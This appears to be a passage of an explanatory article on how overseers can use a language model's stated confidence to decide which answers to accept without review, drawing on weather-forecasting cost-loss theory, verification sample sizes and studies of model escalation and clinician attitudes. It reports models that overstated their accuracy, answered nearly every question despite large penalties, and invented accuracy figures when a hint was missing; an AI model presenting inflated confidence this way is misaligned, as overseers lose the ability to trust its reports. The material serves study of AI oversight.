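| Knowing exactly which answers are wrong | 600 | 0 | 400 | 400 |

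An overseer who trusts the raw 0.9 does worse than one who ignores the model's confidence and reviews everything. Each of the 600 accepted answers has a chance of being correct that is 10 percentage points below the threshold, so it loses 5 × 0.10 = 0.5 on average, or 300 in total. Recalibration prevents this loss but saves nothing compared with reviewing everything, because both groups are below 0.8 and the overseer delegates nothing.

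Model G does save money, because its confidence separates out a group of answers well above the threshold. Each of these 500 answers saves 5 × 0.16 = 0.8, for a total of 400. The two models have the same accuracy, and after recalibration both have a reliability term of zero, so the saving comes from Model G's higher resolution (0.130, compared with 0.015).

Miscalibration affects the overseer's decisions only when it moves an answer across the threshold. If Model G stated 0.86 and 0.14 instead of 0.96 and 0.24, its reliability term would be 0.01, but the overseer would still accept the same 500 answers. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in either direction raises the expected loss, and that the loss grows with the bias. Their proof assumes the true probabilities are spread over the whole range, so some answers are always close to the threshold.

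### The same decision in weather forecasting

Meteorologists call this calculation the *cost-loss model*. A road authority can pay a cost C to grit the roads tonight, or leave them ungritted and suffer a loss L if ice forms. It should grit when the probability of ice exceeds C/L. For an overseer, a review corresponds to gritting and a wrong answer to ice, so the overseer should review when the probability of error exceeds r/e. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces the model to work by Anders Ångström in 1922.

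The model also gives a measure of how useful forecasts are to a particular user. Richardson (2000), in *Skill and relative economic value of the ECMWF ensemble prediction system*, applied it to the forecasts of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). *Relative economic value* is the saving from using the forecasts, as a share of the saving from perfect ones:

V = (E_base − E_forecast) / (E_base − E_perfect)

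E_base is the expense of someone who knows only the base rate and picks the cheaper of always protecting and never protecting. In the example, the cheaper choice is to review everything, at an expense of 1,000. Perfect knowledge would reduce that to 400. Trusting the raw 0.9 has an expense of 1,300, so its value is (1,000 − 1,300)/(1,000 − 400) = −0.5. The recalibrated confidence has a value of 0, and Model G's has a value of 0.67. ECMWF recommends that users whose value is negative go back to the base-rate strategy.

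The value of stated confidence also depends on who uses it. Suppose another overseer has a review cost of 2 and the same error cost of 5, so the threshold is 0.6. This overseer can use the original model's recalibrated confidence to accept the 600 answers at 0.70. The total cost is then 1,700, compared with 2,000 for reviewing everything, and the value is 0.25. No user could get a higher value from this confidence because, as Richardson shows, value peaks when the user's cost-loss ratio equals the base rate of the bad event, here 0.4. An overseer with a threshold above 0.70 or below 0.45 gains nothing from it.

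The Brier skill score averages over such differences. Richardson shows that it equals the share of the possible saving that a group of users achieves in total when their cost-loss ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The recalibrated confidence has a skill score of 0.0625, even though the overseer with a threshold of 0.8 saves nothing.

Real users' cost-loss ratios are not spread evenly. The studies Richardson cites put the ratio at 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for protecting orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for deciding how much fuel an aircraft should carry, and 0.125 for gritting roads. If the cost of reviewing a language model's answer is similarly small relative to the loss from an error, most delegation thresholds will be between about 0.88 and 0.99. The Brier skill score can be a poor guide for such users. It was only 0.06 for ECMWF's five-day forecasts of heavy rain, but the users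 who benefited most got about 60% of the value of perfect forecasts. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather model, therefore reports value for a range of ratios, from users who act on a small probability to those who wait until the event is nearly certain.

These users need graded probabilities. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) compared a single forecast with an ensemble, a set of forecasts that yields probabilities. When predicting unusual warmth one day ahead, the single forecast had value for cost-loss ratios from 0.06 to 0.56, and the ensemble had value from 0.01 to 0.71. A model that only marks its answers "probably right" or "probably wrong" would likewise be of little use to an overseer with a threshold of 0.99.

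An overseer who can't quantify the harm from an error can still find a confidence threshold for accepting answers without review. Richardson suggests asking how likely the bad outcome would have to be for the user to be indifferent between taking the risk and protecting against it. If an overseer would review an answer with a 3% chance of being wrong but not one with a 1% chance, the threshold is between 0.97 and 0.99.

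### How many checks a high threshold needs

A threshold of 0.99 is only useful if the overseer can establish that answers stated at 0.99 are right that often. The calculation is easiest when a test turns up no errors. If the true error rate is 1%, the chance of n correct answers in a row is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 299. After 299 answers without an error, the overseer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a simple version of this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a certain complication. After n operations without one, the risk could still be as high as 3/n.

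| Cost of an error (review = 1) | Delegation threshold | Error-free checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 14 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 59 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 299 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 2,995 |

Verifying a threshold takes about three times as many checks as the ratio of error cost to review cost, so the checks together always cost about as much as three accepted errors. An overseer who starts by reviewing every answer needs no extra checks, because the early reviews also serve as the test. But every answer counted in the test must have stated confidence at or above the threshold. A record of 10,000 answers provides little evidence about a threshold of 0.999 if only 200 of them had confidence that high.

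A model that is good enough can easily fail the test. If its true error rate is 0.5%, half the permitted rate, it has a 22% chance of getting all 299 answers right. The overseer can allow one error by extending the test to 473 answers, which raises the chance of passing to 32%. To pass reliably, a model needs an error rate far below the permitted one, or a much longer test that allows more errors.

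*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) shows that a high compliance rate can still leave many failures. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking complied with the rules in 99.944% of cases on internal safety benchmarks, which still means more than 500 violations per million queries. Verifying 99.999% reliability ("five nines") would take about 300,000 independent test cases without a single error.

Independence is hard to achieve. The same paper finds that models' failures cluster heavily in a small subset of inputs. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) argues that they also repeat, so that a limited catalogue of error types covers most failures in a narrow area of use. Three hundred correct answers are therefore much weaker evidence than the table suggests if they cover only thirty questions, or if the questions all avoid the difficult inputs. If errors do repeat, the overseer can send the known types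 to review. According to *The Architecture of Errors*, common types turn up early, while each further rare type takes more observed failures to find than the last.

### Selective prediction and statistical guarantees

*Selective prediction* means answering some questions and abstaining on others. Researchers describe a system that does this by its *coverage*, the share of questions it answers, and its error rate on those questions. For the overseer with a threshold of 0.8, Model G has a coverage of 50% and an error rate of 4%.

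The overseer can choose the threshold from the costs or from a limit on the error rate, and the two methods may give different results. Suppose Model G had 100 more answers with a true accuracy of 85%. That accuracy is above the cost-based threshold of 0.8, so accepting the answers would save 25. It would also raise the error rate among accepted answers from 4% to 5.8%, so an organization with a 5% limit would have to forgo the saving. Such a limit makes sense if the organization can't put a price on errors or has promised its customers a certain quality.

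Neither choice comes with a guarantee, because both rely on estimated accuracies. To get one, the overseer can fix the threshold, grade a fresh random sample of the answers above it, and calculate the highest error rate compatible with the result. The error-free tests above are the simplest case. Trying several thresholds on the same sample and keeping the best one weakens the guarantee. With ten thresholds, each has to pass at 99.5% confidence to keep the overall confidence at 95%, and the number of error-free answers needed for a 1% limit rises from 299 to 528.

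It also matters which quantity a guarantee covers. *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025) has a model write n programs for the same task and groups those that behave identically. The system returns a program if its group contains at least a share τ of the samples, and abstains otherwise. If the model's true rate of producing programs like this one is C, and C is below τ, the probability of returning it by mistake is at most

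exp(−n × D(τ‖C)),

where D is the relative entropy from the logarithmic score. With 50 samples, a program that the model writes half the time has less than a 1 in 15,000 chance of reaching a share of 80%.

Even a strong guarantee about sampling agreement doesn't show that an answer is correct, because a model can repeat the same wrong program in nearly every sample. Conformal methods don't limit the share of accepted answers that are wrong either. An overseer can estimate that share by grading a sample of accepted answers, but the estimate no longer holds once the questions change.

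### Whether models apply the threshold themselves

So far the overseer has applied the threshold, but in practice an agent often decides for itself whether to act or ask. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how eight models make this decision, using records of hotel bookings, loan applications, film ratings and Wikipedia comments. The model first made a yes/no prediction, such as whether a guest would cancel a booking. It then saw its prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate to a person. Most prompts included a hint about the accuracy to expect, for example that a simple rule predicted the outcome correctly in 91% of similar cases. By varying the stated accuracy, the researchers could estimate where each model switched from escalating to implementing.

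The switching points ranged from 53% for GPT-5 mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B, so Llama would have escalated more than half the time even with perfect accuracy. Model size and family did not predict the switching point. GPT-5 nano switched at 91%, 38 points higher than GPT-5 mini. The prompts did not mention costs, so none of these values was wrong in itself, but replacing one of these GPT-5 models with the other could drastically change an organization's escalation rate.

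The models also estimated their own accuracy poorly when the hint was missing. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred each model's implied accuracy from how often it escalated, and it was too high in 201 of 304 cases. GPT-5 mini's implied accuracy averaged 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%, but the errors ranged from 38 points too low on some loan applications to 27 points too high on some Wikipedia comments.

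They then stated the costs. If an error costs four times as much as escalating, the threshold is 0.75. These are the shares of decisions that matched it:

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs stated | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Fine-tuning Qwen on worked examples of the calculation raised its share of correct decisions to nearly 100%, including on film ratings, which were not in its training data. But the examples taught the model to read the accuracy from the hint. Without the hint, it made up an accuracy, typically between 75% and 85%, and its share of correct decisions at this cost ratio fell to between 48% and 68%. The arithmetic is easy to teach, and a program can do it anyway, so the difficulty is in obtaining a probability good enough to use.

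Wang, Zhou and colleagues found a more extreme failure in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (January 2026). Ten models could answer or abstain, scoring 1 point for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. As with the earlier penalty of 3, a model should answer only if its confidence exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is about 99% for a penalty of 100. Yet the models answered almost every question at every penalty, even when the prompt told them to use their confidence to decide.

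The models' stated confidence didn't change with the penalty either, which is reassuring because a higher penalty doesn't make an answer less likely to be right. This let Wang and colleagues ignore the models' decisions and apply the threshold to the stated confidence themselves. The results below are for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, with penalties of 10 or more. Scores are average points divided by 1 + λ.

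| Model | Model decides | Threshold applied from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5 mini | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPT-5 nano | −0.688 | −0.004 |

The threshold improved every model's score, but a system that always abstained would have scored 0 and beaten them all. In Richardson's terms, the raw confidence had negative value here. Gemini 3 Flash was overconfident by about 50 percentage points on average, so many wrong answers passed even a strict threshold. GPT-5 nano came closest to 0, probably because its average confidence was only 51%, so few of its answers passed. Wang and colleagues did not take the obvious next step of recalibrating the confidence. Newer models have replaced most of those in both studies, and the exact figures may not apply to the newer ones.

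### When the reviewer makes mistakes

The threshold formula has assumed that reviews catch every error. Richardson's general version of the cost-loss model allows for protection that works only partly. If a reviewer catches a fraction k of the errors, a review can prevent only k × e of the loss, and the threshold becomes

1 − r/(k × e).

With the same costs as before and a reviewer who catches half the errors, the threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.6, so the overseer should now accept the original model's 600 answers at 0.70 without review. Accepting them is better than reviewing them only because the reviews catch fewer errors, and the total cost is 1,850, compared with 1,000 for an overseer whose reviews catch everything. Someone overseeing work that people can barely judge could get a low threshold for the same reason, and should also consider not using the work at all.

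A fallible reviewer can still benefit from the model's confidence. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) model a person who sees an AI system's answer and confidence, then chooses between that answer and their own. The best strategy is to follow the AI when its answer is more likely to be right than the person's. Li and Steyvers derive the resulting accuracy from the person's accuracy, the AI's accuracy and the AI's *metacognitive sensitivity*, which they measure by AUROC.

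They tested the model on 110 people, who watched moving dots and judged which of four colours was most common. Each person worked with one of five simulated assistants for 100 trials and learned the correct answer after each trial. The predictions below come from inserting each group's unaided accuracy into the formula.

| Assistant's accuracy | Assistant's AUROC | People alone | Predicted accuracy with assistant | Observed accuracy with assistant |
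|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

With the assistant's accuracy held at 0.66, confidence that better separated right answers from wrong ones raised people's final accuracy from 0.67 to 0.78. The assistant with an accuracy of 0.55 and an AUROC of 0.99 helped more than any of the three more accurate assistants with a lower AUROC, so an organization that chose by accuracy alone would have picked a less helpful one.

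The participants came fairly close to the predictions, but they had immediate feedback, which let them learn what the confidence numbers meant, while overseers often learn of errors late or never. The benefit also depends on the person having something to contribute. In the model, a person who only guesses should always follow the AI, so its confidence makes no difference to the result.

### What professionals would accept

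Professionals might not delegate even at a verified threshold. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 136 US prescribers about AI that prescribes on its own. Utah is already piloting an AI agent that processes prescription renewals for 192 drugs.

The survey described a mechanism that stops the AI and passes the case to a clinician when calibrated confidence falls below a threshold. Without this mechanism, 67.4% of respondents would not permit AI to prescribe. Respondents also rated two systems against one that never escalates, on a scale from 1 (much worse for patient safety) to 5 (much better). Calibrated escalation averaged 3.71 and uncalibrated escalation averaged 2.06, so respondents considered an unreliable confidence threshold worse than none.

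People can require the mechanism without accepting its decisions. Support for letting AI prescribe without a clinician's approval was at most about 5% for new prescriptions and for refills of high-risk drugs. It was highest, at 23.5%, for refills of low-risk drugs for patients without complex conditions. The questions about support did not specify an error rate, so the survey can't show whether a verified accuracy of 99.9% would change many minds. Most respondents came from a single university hospital system, and LaRocco and colleagues expect that the topic drew somewhat negative answers.

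The clinicians' preferences also depended on why the AI's confidence was low. If several treatments were reasonable, 71.0% wanted to see the options with the AI's confidence in each. If the AI had seen few similar patients, only 36.9% wanted this, and 46.9% preferred to get the clinical data without a recommendation. Both cases might produce a stated confidence of 0.6, so a clinician couldn't tell them apart from that number alone.

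No option won a majority when survey respondents were asked who should set the threshold, but only 5.3% chose AI companies. The threshold depends on how much harm an error would cause, and a company that sells the system bears only part of that harm. When asked about a harmful prescription, respondents assigned more responsibility to organizations than to the clinician and patient. The difference was smallest when the AI had reported low confidence and a clinician had reviewed and approved the prescription.

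### What a confidence cutoff leaves out

A group of answers can be well above the threshold on average and still contain answers that need review. Suppose 40 of Model G's 500 answers at 0.96 concern drug interactions, and only 24 of those are correct, while 456 of the other 460 are. Reviewing the 40 costs 40 and prevents 16 errors that would have cost 80. The total cost falls from 600 to 560, and people who ask about drug interactions no longer face a 40% error rate. But finding such subgroups takes data. Verifying a 1% error rate separately in each of ten subjects takes about 3,000 error-free answers, compared with 300 for all subjects together.

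Correlated errors are a problem even if stated confidence is right on average in every subject. When an overseer accepts 500 independent answers at 0.96, about 10 to 30 will nearly always be wrong. But if all 500 depend on one assumption that has a 4% chance of being wrong, there will usually be no errors and occasionally 500. The expected loss is 100 in both cases, so the threshold rule treats them the same, although the loss in the second case can reach 2,500. Richardson points out that people who want to avoid large losses protect themselves at lower probabilities than the cost-loss ratio implies. An overseer with the same aim would set a higher threshold or limit how many related answers to accept unchecked.

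Averages are least useful when a few errors are far more serious than the rest. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) treats the probability of failure separately from its expected severity. Suppose most errors cost 5, but one in 1,000 costs 100,000. The average cost of an error is then about 105, and the threshold rises from 0.8 to 0.99, so the overseer should no longer accept Model G's answers at 0.96. If the overseer did accept them, a severe error would occur on average once in 25,000 answers. Until the first one, every recorded error would cost 5, and the threshold of 0.8 would look correct.

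For such tasks, an overseer has to rely mostly on other safeguards. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes that delegation should also depend on how critical a task is, how easily its result can be verified, and whether its effects can be undone. It argues for stricter limits on irreversible actions, such as sending an email, deleting a database or executing a trade, than on reversible ones, such as drafting an email. An overseer can apply this by requiring approval for every irreversible action, whatever the model's stated confidence, which also removes the incentive to inflate that confidence.

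Organizations can also delegate by degrees. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) combines an AI system's recommendation with one from an established process and adjusts the weight of each as evidence accumulates. The AI's weight depends mainly on its validated record and the risks involved, rather than on its reported confidence. In simulations, this policy scored best of six when the AI's quality was fragile, improving or high, but a simpler rule that stayed close to the established process did better when the AI was persistently poor. Dixon tested the policy only in simulations and on historical market data. It suits decisions where an organization can follow a recommendation partway, such as how much to invest, but not yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to send an email.
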